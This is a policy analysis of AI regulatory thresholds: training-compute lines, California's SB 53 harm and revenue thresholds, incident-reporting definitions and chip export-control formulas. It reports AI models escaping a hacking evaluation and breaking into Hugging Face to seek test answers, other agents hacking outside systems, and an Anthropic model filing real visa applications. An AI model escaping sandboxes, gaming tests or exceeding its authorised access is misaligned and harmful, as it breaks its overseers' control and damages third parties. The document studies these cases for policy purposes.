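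The computer scientist Samar Ansari found that the EU's Act, Biden's order and Britain's voluntary code all ignore the computation a model uses to produce its answers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the size of the effect surely varies from task to task.

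A model's ability can be only loosely connected to how well it predicts text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, meaning that they were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. California's definition counts the compute for that stage, which addresses part of this problem, but a regulator who looked only at pretraining would have treated the two models as equals.

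Sara Hooker made the general argument in 2024, before reasoning models were on the market. In Ansari's summary, Hooker held that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that risk doesn't always rise with compute, and that thresholds ignore how people use a model. Events have mostly confirmed this, but they haven't settled Heim and Koessler's reply that a threshold only has to work as a first filter. Ansari reports that most researchers have since accepted that position, including some who are quite critical of thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also accepted it, and concluded that lawmakers shouldn't use training compute alone.

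But a filter works only if it misses few dangerous models, because the models it misses don't get the later tests. So the case for using compute as a filter depends on the most capable models being above the line, and until December 2026 most people assumed they were.

### Anthropic's disclosure and Sacks's figure

In October 2026, Anthropic's draft federal bill, which set the line at 10^25 FLOP, was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, responded with a post entitled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He thought some of the ideas reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed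 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the proposed line was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of the leading models, and small developers would find the costs harder to bear than rich laboratories would.

Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models. He said most of those released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and some had used far less. The fullest account is a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up further without larger training runs.

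The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because Sacks could be right about the biggest models and McCandlish about most of Anthropic's. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. The largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so some company may well have reached 10^27 by now. But Sacks's argument requires 10^25 to be far below anything at the frontier, and at least some frontier Claude models were within a factor of ten of it.

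The disclosure is a bigger problem for the three state laws. Under their definitions, a Claude model below 10^26 isn't a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic clarified that its figure includes the training done after the first stage, which California also counts, so the usual excuse that companies count different things doesn't seem to apply. McCandlish also said that the 10^26 line had left out the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the line seems to have missed at least one case of actual harm.

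LawAI, a legal research institute, told the drafters of the California report that a threshold might prove both too broad and too narrow, which it called "a truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible, result." The European threshold is now somewhat too broad, and the American one is considerably too narrow.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, shows how badly outsiders had misjudged Claude's training compute. Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of this kind, had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26. After the disclosure, Nesov worked through a version with a quarter of that. He changed the assumed number format, chip efficiency and amount of text per parameter to make it fit what Anthropic seems to earn and spend when it runs the models. If changing three assumptions can cut the estimate by three quarters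 without contradicting anything public, the public facts don't determine the number very precisely.

Someone with the right records could confirm a developer's compute count, but AI companies keep the figures secret from competitors, as McCandlish acknowledged, so the public has to rely on whatever number someone chooses to quote. This weakens the claim that compute is easy to check. Sacks's figure of 10^27 is easy to compare with 10^25, but hardly anyone outside the laboratories could tell how accurate it was for Claude.

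McCandlish's statement has the same weakness. It gave no figure for any particular model, and it came from a company that was campaigning for a line of 10^25. There are still reasons to believe it. McCandlish said that publishing the information would put Anthropic at some disadvantage to its competitors, and that a lower line might affect Anthropic more than most developers because its training is more efficient. A few days earlier, a staff member of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had also pointed to algorithms, saying that gains in compute efficiency seemed to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

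Nesov also noticed the word "most." Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the state laws still cover Anthropic because of those models, and the models the line misses are a smaller problem than they seem. But a company with one very good model just below the line and nothing above it would not be covered at all.

### How far any value is grounded

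People who worry about the same danger disagree about where to limit training compute, though their numbers ought to be similar if danger really began near some amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements to prevent an AI catastrophe. Four of them would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

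The lowest of these limits would forbid a training run one twentieth the size of GPT-4's, while the highest would allow one twice as large as Grok 4's. This thousandfold spread probably reflects different views about whether to stop AI development where it is or roll it back, and about how much margin to leave for better algorithms. It can't come from different readings of the evidence about danger, because hardly any such evidence exists.

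The US government has been no more consistent. Biden's order set its line for biology models a thousand times below the general one. About a year later, the same administration's Treasury Department wrote rules on American investment in Chinese AI companies. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, those rules prohibit certain deals above 10^25 for models in general and 10^24 for biology models, which is only ten times lower. The two measures have different purposes, so their general lines might reasonably differ, but that does not clearly explain why the biology line is a thousand times lower than the general one in the order and only ten times lower in the Treasury rules.

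For a treaty, the choice also depends on what inspectors can find. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how easily satellites could spot data centres of different sizes, assuming nobody was trying to hide them. The middle column below adds how much computation each data centre could do in five months at the chip speed Clark assumed.

| H100 chips | Compute in five months | Chance of finding the building |
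| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | about 10^26 FLOP | Good, because it needs a large cooling plant |
| 1,000 | about 10^25 FLOP | Poor, because its cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | about 10^24 FLOP | Very poor, because it fits in a 12-metre container |

So a limit of 10^24 would forbid something a violator could do inside a shipping container, while 10^26 is about the lowest limit satellites could help to enforce. (The cut-off at 10,000 chips rests on one study, and an intelligence agency might do better.) That is why backslashN called McCandlish's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. If a company can advance the frontier with less than 10^26, a hidden cluster might too. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and guessed that even with the latest methods, a model like Anthropic's Fable 5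 would still take about 10^26, which is close to the least that satellites could help to detect.

Some compute thresholds are still better than others. A lawmaker who wants to cover the 20 largest models can find a threshold that does so, at least roughly, and can defend it as a way of using a regulator's time, but not as the point where danger starts.

### What lawmakers could use instead

Anthropic called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the line to 10^25 for large developers. That would match the European threshold and cover any Claude model whose training compute falls between the two numbers. But if better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports, they would offset the tenfold reduction in about two and a half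 years.

Sacks's worry about small firms has some merit. By Clark's estimate, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip time in 2024, or $10 million with an allowance for bugs and failed runs, and falling hardware prices should have roughly halved that since. Plenty of startups can raise $5 million. But raising the compute line is a clumsy way to protect them, because it also exempts large companies with efficient methods. Lawmakers can exempt small firms directly. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Sacks that many of the rules the company had supported did so based on revenue or spending on training. With such an exemption, lawmakers can set the compute line to catch the most dangerous models without having to use it to protect startups. The remaining dispute is over what counts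 as a large developer, and Sacks may still have a case against the wording of a particular bill.

Some people would define the frontier by comparison with the best models of the day. Epoch AI does this in its database, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out. A relative definition keeps the number of models manageable. In the past, a typical year had about three notable models with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 such models in 2030, compared with a running total of 235 above the fixed line of 10^26.

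Developers would also need to know how much compute their competitors used, which is often secret. If the largest run is Grok 4's, a tenth of it is 5 × 10^25, but if Sacks's figure is right, a tenth is 10^26. A Claude model at 7 × 10^25 would be covered if the regulator accepted the first figure but not if it accepted the second. A line that rises with the largest run would also exempt efficient developers whenever a wasteful one did an enormous run. To avoid that, the rule would have to compare models' abilities, as the EU's definition of "high-impact capabilities" does.

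LawAI argued that regulators will eventually be confident that older models don't need special attention, and will want to lift the duties on them. A relative line does this automatically. But a model that could help somebody make a weapon doesn't lose that ability when a better model appears. LawAI's argument works if officials have watched the older models in use and found little harm, but not if the models have merely fallen in a ranking.

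Regulating companies instead of models would deal with the Claude problem most directly. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on developing AI, regardless of whether its best model used 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Accountants already check spending every year. The *California Report* advised against the usual versions of this idea, which go by a company's overall size. Small companies can build influential models, as DeepSeek did, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had few employees by the standards of big business. A line based on total size would also cover large firms from other industries that were only trying AI out. These are good objections to counting staff or total revenue, but they are much weaker against counting money spent on AI development. A cheap but dangerous model from a small company would still escape regulation.

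The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a definition based on the abilities that matter for catastrophic risk and keep it up to date. In principle this is the best of the proposals because it measures something much closer to danger, but it couldn't trigger any duty until there was a model to test. The agency would also have to choose tests that everybody trusts, and the *California Report* expressed uncertainty about which tests deserve that trust. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who criticize compute thresholds, still want a clear line because a test with many qualitative parts would leave developers uncertain.

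The compute line looks less foolish beside these alternatives than it does alone. It is still the only measure a developer can use to know, before training starts, that a particular model will need testing. So it makes sense to keep it for that purpose, at about 10^25 operations, and accept the extra false alarms. For duties that concern a company as a whole, such as publishing a safety framework or protecting employees who report problems, spending on AI development would be a better trigger than a count of operations, and Claude's efficiency couldn't undermine it.

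Any compute line also needs a way to include models that should be covered but fall below it. In Europe, the Commission can designate such models, and a scientific panel can alert it to them. The American states have nothing comparable. California's first review of its definition is due by 1 January 2027, which leaves less than a month to take McCandlish's disclosure into account.

The secrecy would be easier to fix than the choice of number. Developers could report each model's compute to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator could publish how many models fell in each range without naming them. Officials could then see how little compute the most capable models had needed and set the line below that. If the notices that developers already send to the European Commission include compute totals, some Commission officials may have known for months what the public learned on 4 December.

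## Deaths, dollars and revenue as legal lines

Training compute determines which models the American state laws cover, but the laws also include thresholds measured in people and dollars. Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The law's fuller duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Most people will find these figures easier to grasp than 10^26 FLOP, but lawmakers explained them no better. In July 2026, AI models got out of an evaluation at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems, and California's law didn't require OpenAI to report it.

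### How large a disaster has to be

A large disaster doesn't count as catastrophic under SB 53 unless it also happens in one of a few ways. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft
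- evades the control of its developer or user

If a model gave bad medical advice that killed 200 people one at a time, the definition wouldn't cover it.

An analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traces the choice of these kinds of harm to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which advised lawmakers to concentrate on dangers beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee gives no comparable reason for the size of the thresholds, which changed from bill to bill. SB 1047 used mass casualties or $500 million of damage. In July 2025 the committee described SB 53's threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. By September the number of deaths had fallen to 50, a change missing from the committee's long list of recent changes.

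The final figures equate one casualty with $20 million of damage, while the July figures implied $10 million. American regulators commonly value a prevented death at a little over $10 million, so neither ratio is absurd. But SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, which suggests that nobody calculated the line from the value of a prevented death.

The exact threshold hardly matters when a developer is planning ahead. Large developers have to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but no one can predict whether a future attack would kill 40 people or 60. A developer worried about an engineered virus would have to plan for it under any of these thresholds. The wording matters much more after something has gone wrong, when the developer has to decide whether to tell the government.

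### The cost of a training run

SB 1047's cost condition of $100 million was meant to reassure startups. Developers would have calculated the cost themselves from average market prices for cloud computing. At first, the condition would have added little to the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, since Clark estimated that a run of that size would cost $104 million.

The two thresholds would soon have diverged. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, $100 million pays for about 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and 4 × 10^26 in 2028. Since a model had to meet both conditions, cheaper chips would have raised the effective compute threshold every year and exempted increasingly capable models.

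California and New York both eventually dropped the cost condition and turned to revenue instead.

### A revenue line set by bargaining

The $500 million revenue line in SB 53 was a concession rather than an estimate of what companies can afford, and its origin is unusually well documented. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase from $100 million among the changes legislators made to narrow the bill "to address opposition concerns". They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

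Bargaining greatly reduced the maximum penalty. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a developer's first offence, so the maximum would have been at least $10 million for any model the bill covered. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

Revenue is a reasonable proxy for a company's ability to bear the cost of compliance. Accountants already measure it, and SB 53 includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company can't avoid the fuller duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. Raising the revenue line probably exempted few companies at the time, since hardly anyone had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

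Revenue is a bad proxy for danger, though. A startup that raises $3 billion from investors, trains a powerful model and uses it only in-house may have no revenue. It would still have to report critical incidents, and to publish a short notice if it released the model. But it wouldn't have to write a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of the model. The law also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company whose sales jump from $400 million to $4 billion keeps its lighter duties until January. The legislature acknowledged part of this problem in its findings, which say that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

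Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that New York and Illinois shortened California's deadline for reporting incidents but kept essentially the same definition of what a developer must report.

| | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (as amended in March 2026) | SB 315, Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | Essentially as in SB 53 | Essentially as in SB 53 |
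| Money line | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, for the fuller duties | Revenue above $500 million, for the fuller duties | A revenue line, for the fuller duties |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Must somebody be hurt first? | No | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

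### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking computers, and it ran them in an isolated environment. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they had inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own evaluation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models compromised systems at both companies, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

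*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Others have given different reasons why OpenAI didn't have to report it. KQED says that the law covers only incidents that hurt people or cause catastrophic harm, and that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed the compute line.

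The statute mostly settles the matter. It requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", which can take any of four forms:

- **Tampering with weights.** Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
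- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

OpenAI did lose control of its models in the ordinary sense, but there is no report of any injury, so the clauses on weights and loss of control don't apply. The catastrophe clause is slightly harder to rule out, because an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the dangers SB 53 addresses. But a risk is catastrophic under the law only if it involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and nothing suggests that the break-in came close to either threshold.

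That leaves deception, the only clause with an exemption for evaluations. The exemption is narrower than KQED's wording suggests, since it covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exemption probably didn't apply. The bigger obstacle to applying the clause is that it requires deception, and a model can break through a barrier without deceiving its developer, though a lawyer could argue that hiding an escape from the developer's monitoring is deceptive. This may be why *ASSURE Act* (Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), a summary of a new California bill, calls it "unclear" whether the attack met the threshold.

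McCandlish could also be right about compute, since outsiders don't know whether the models had used more than 10^26 operations. Even if they had, the clauses that fit the incident best would still have required an injury. The requirement of actual harm is therefore the best explanation for the result, and it doesn't depend on the exemption for evaluations or the compute line.

It also means the figures of 50 people and $1 billion mattered less here than they seem to. Under the loss-of-control clause, a single injury would have been enough to require a report. Even if the legislature had lowered the threshold from 50 people to 10, OpenAI wouldn't have had to file one.

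This requirement came partly from the same bargaining as the revenue line. The committee's list of concessions includes limiting some kinds of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm." The law's whistleblower section keeps a slightly wider definition, which helps determine which employees the law protects. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, stealing a model's weights also counts if it leads only to property damage.

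### Why a harm line misses near misses

Newsom wrote in his 2024 veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, but the reporting rule he signed a year later mostly applies only after someone has been hurt.

Suppose that AI models escape from testing 50 times a year, and that each escape has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe (both figures are invented). A regulator who hears only about catastrophes would wait 20 years for the first report, on average, and would have a 61% chance of receiving none in ten years. If the danger were ten times smaller, that chance would be 95%. Ten years without a report would therefore be weak evidence that the danger was small.

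A regulator who hears about every escape gets 50 reports in the first year and can learn how each one happened. If developers become careless and escapes rise to 200 a year, that regulator will notice, but a regulator who hears only about catastrophes still has an 82% chance of getting no reports in a year.

Harm also depends partly on luck. OpenAI's models broke into a company that hosts AI software. If they had instead disrupted a hospital and a patient had been injured, OpenAI's mistake would have been much the same, but the law would have required a report.

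By November 2026 the governor's office was referring to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from testing and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of these breakouts has clearly met the definition that the three states share. They report that one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government site with Medicare statistics, and that OpenAI waited a month before telling the government. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test at an outside laboratory, and Google took nearly two months to tell the public. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would not have sped up either disclosure, because it applies only to incidents the law covers.

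Some milder cases would also be useful to know about. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. No one processed them, and Anthropic itself reported the incident. It was almost harmless, but the same fault could matter a great deal on a different website.

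Europe's experience suggests that a definition without numbers can give officials more room to act. The AI Act's "serious incidents" include deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta think this definition arguably also left out the Hugging Face attack. But the Commission had said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches count, and OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The vagueness gave the company a reason to be cautious but left it unsure what the law required.

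California could still act by other means. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). But a state can sue only over incidents it knows about, and California learned of this one because the victim and then OpenAI chose to make it public.

### The case for a narrow trigger

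Senator Wiener described the reportable incidents as "carefully defined", and there are good reasons to define them narrowly. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report a developer files. If developers had to report all unexpected model behavior, they would send thousands of trivial cases, partly to protect themselves, and officials might overlook the serious ones. A death is also easy to recognize, while engineers can disagree about whether something was a near miss.

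A separate argument for exempting evaluations is that it avoids discouraging testing. Developers run many tests in which they try to make a model lie or evade its controls, and they want to find as many failures as possible. If they had to report each failure to the state as an incident, they could improve their records by testing less. The number of reports would then fall as the models became more dangerous, which would be a severe case of Goodhart's law.

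These arguments justify a definite trigger better than they justify waiting for an injury. A law could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to a system outside the developer's control. Such access is fairly definite, the victim can often confirm it, and a test that stays inside its isolated environment would never trigger a report. If the known cases number in the dozens, an agency could read a report on every one. Filing a report takes the developer little effort, and the earlier arithmetic on misses and false alarms supports a low threshold when the duty is light. The state could then use the thresholds for deaths and damage for something weightier, such as deciding whether to order an outside investigation.

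GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection if they report early and candidly. This answers the worry that companies would stop looking for problems, but the protection would need limits, or a careless developer could escape liability by reporting promptly.

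SB 53's purpose is another reason not to wait for harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains that the law's light design was meant to produce evidence about AI risks so that legislators could write better rules later. The law should therefore collect evidence from near misses, which are plentiful and don't involve the harm itself. The study supports the law's approach but says California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

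### What California now proposes

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but that is true of only some of its numbers. The yearly review in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* covers the compute and revenue thresholds, but not the definition of a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident, which is the one that failed in July.

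Newsom started a separate review in September, ordering state agencies to draft new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state published on 18 November. It recommends that the state expand incident reporting, set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development (Governor of California, 2026, press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Under the recommendations, the state could also order the shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law.

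The first bill to address the subject is Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act, introduced in December 2026. It would extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report them, instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would assign evaluators to work inside the large developers, so the government would no longer depend entirely on what companies choose to tell it.

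The bill would also replace the revenue line with a spending line. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would cover the startup with $3 billion from investors and nothing to sell. It would also keep covering a company whose models use unusually little compute, as long as at least one of them still made it a frontier developer. Spending on frontier AI is harder to check than revenue because a company's accounts may not separate it from other research, so the state would need rules on what to include.

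SB 1047 set $100 million as the minimum cost of training a model, and an early draft of SB 53 set it as the minimum revenue of a large developer. Now it is the threshold for a year's research spending. A company could easily exceed one of these thresholds and fall far short of another. Lawmakers seem to have kept choosing $100 million because it is a round number that sounds too large for a small business.

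## Chip performance formulas in export controls

The US government uses a formula to help decide which AI chips companies may sell to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, scores each chip by how much arithmetic it can do. A chip that scores above a certain threshold needs a licence, and for most of the time since 2022 the default has been to refuse licences for China. BIS has revised the rules repeatedly, sometimes because manufacturers had designed chips to fall just under a threshold and sometimes because the government had changed its mind about what China should be able to buy.

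### How the score works

*Total processing performance* (TPP) is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Longer numbers are more precise but take more circuitry to multiply, so a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the length makes the two speeds comparable. For Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, both give the same score:

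312 × 16 = 4,992

624 × 8 = 4,992

If the results differ, the highest one counts, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The H100, which came out two years after the A100, scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. The H20, which Nvidia later made for the Chinese market, scores 148 × 16 = 2,368.

*Performance density* is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres, leaving out separate memory. The A100's density is 4,992 / 826 = 6.0, the H100's is 15,824 / 814 = 19.4, and the H20's is 2,368 / 814 = 2.9. CSET calls density a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since newer manufacturing methods fit more computing into the same area. The H20 is an exception because it is about as advanced as the H100, but Nvidia disabled most of its capacity for arithmetic.

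| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The last two columns, link speed and memory bandwidth, don't affect TPP, but they matter because a chip often has to wait for data. Link speed is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, which is important when a developer splits one model across thousands of them. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip reads from its own memory.

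### The first line and the A800

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 (the rule used a nearly identical score under another name) and its link speed was at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 exceeded the first threshold by only 4% and exactly met the second. Officials had evidently set the thresholds just low enough to cover it.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by designing chips that met just one. It kept the A100's arithmetic performance, cut the link speed to 400 GB/s, and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100 to make the H800, which was legal to sell there even though its TPP was more than three times the limit. BIS acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training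 capability".

This was predictable because the rule joined two measures with "and". A designer will reduce whichever one customers will miss less, and buyers of the A800 could make up for some of the lost link speed with better software.

### October 2023: density replaces link speed

A year later BIS dropped link speed. Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needed a full licence if it had either:

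- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92

The first test caught the A800 and H800. The second was meant to "preempt future workarounds", according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. BIS wanted to prevent buyers from getting around the rule by buying many small chips instead of a few large ones. If a manufacturer cut the H100 design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of 3,956, well under 4,800, but it would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would still need a licence.

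CSET suggests that officials would have liked simply to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600, but this would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Using density let them restrict small modern chips while exempting most old ones. However, density can be hard for outsiders to calculate. When CSET scored more than 100 chips from public sources, it couldn't find the area it needed to calculate density for some of them.

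The revision also made the score more reliable. Companies had told BIS that the 2022 instructions didn't specify which of several ways to count a chip's operations. BIS agreed and wrote a stricter definition. One company had also complained that hardly anybody could understand the rules. BIS denied this but simplified the calculation.

The formulas are harder to apply when a Chinese company orders chips from a foreign factory. According to CSET, factories can't work out TPP or density from the design files they receive, so they mostly have to trust the customer. Under the 2023 rule, they had to investigate further if a product would have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. This may not have been enough. In 2024, investigators found a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, even though TSMC was not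 supposed to supply Huawei. BIS has since required factories to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled unless someone shows otherwise.

### A chip 32 points under the line

The 2023 rule also had a lower tier, which required exporters to notify BIS before sending a chip to China. A data-centre chip was in this tier if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it met neither test, though its TPP was only 32 points below the threshold in the first. Nvidia also made a version of its best gaming chip, the RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 4,700, just below the 4,800 at which gaming chips required notice.

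Nvidia had to cut performance much more to get under the limit this time. The A800 lost a third of its link speed, but the H20 had 85% less arithmetic performance than the H100. This made the H20 far worse for training large models, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The second formula therefore achieved much of what BIS wanted, even though Nvidia designed a product around it.

It did much less to limit the use of finished models. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, fills 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it from memory to write one token for one user. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can do this about 48 times a second. An H20 reads 4,000, so it can do it about 57 times. The H20 can do the arithmetic for more than 2,000 tokens a second, so its memory speed sets the limit, and it beats the banned H100 on this task. When a chip serves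 many users at once, it can use each reading of memory for all of them, and arithmetic matters more. But as developers began to get better answers by letting models reason for longer, chips that were good at producing tokens became more valuable than officials would have expected in 2023.

### The country quotas

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule, also covered the weights of some advanced closed models. The US and 18 allies, which Export Compliance Daily lists, could buy chips fairly freely, and China remained largely shut out. Most other countries each got a quota of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s:

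790,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 49,900

Adding up TPP across chips is a sensible way to write a quota, since a limit on the number of chips would have encouraged everyone to buy the most powerful ones. But TPP doesn't show who needs the computing or what they will do with it, and India had the same quota as Malta.

A large exemption also let any one buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without drawing on the country's quota. Thirty buyers at that limit could bring in 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the quota allowed in three years. BIS considered such small orders low risk, but a smuggler could have set up thirty companies to place them.

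Nobody found out how well the quotas would have worked, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It didn't formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026.

### What changed for the H20 and H200

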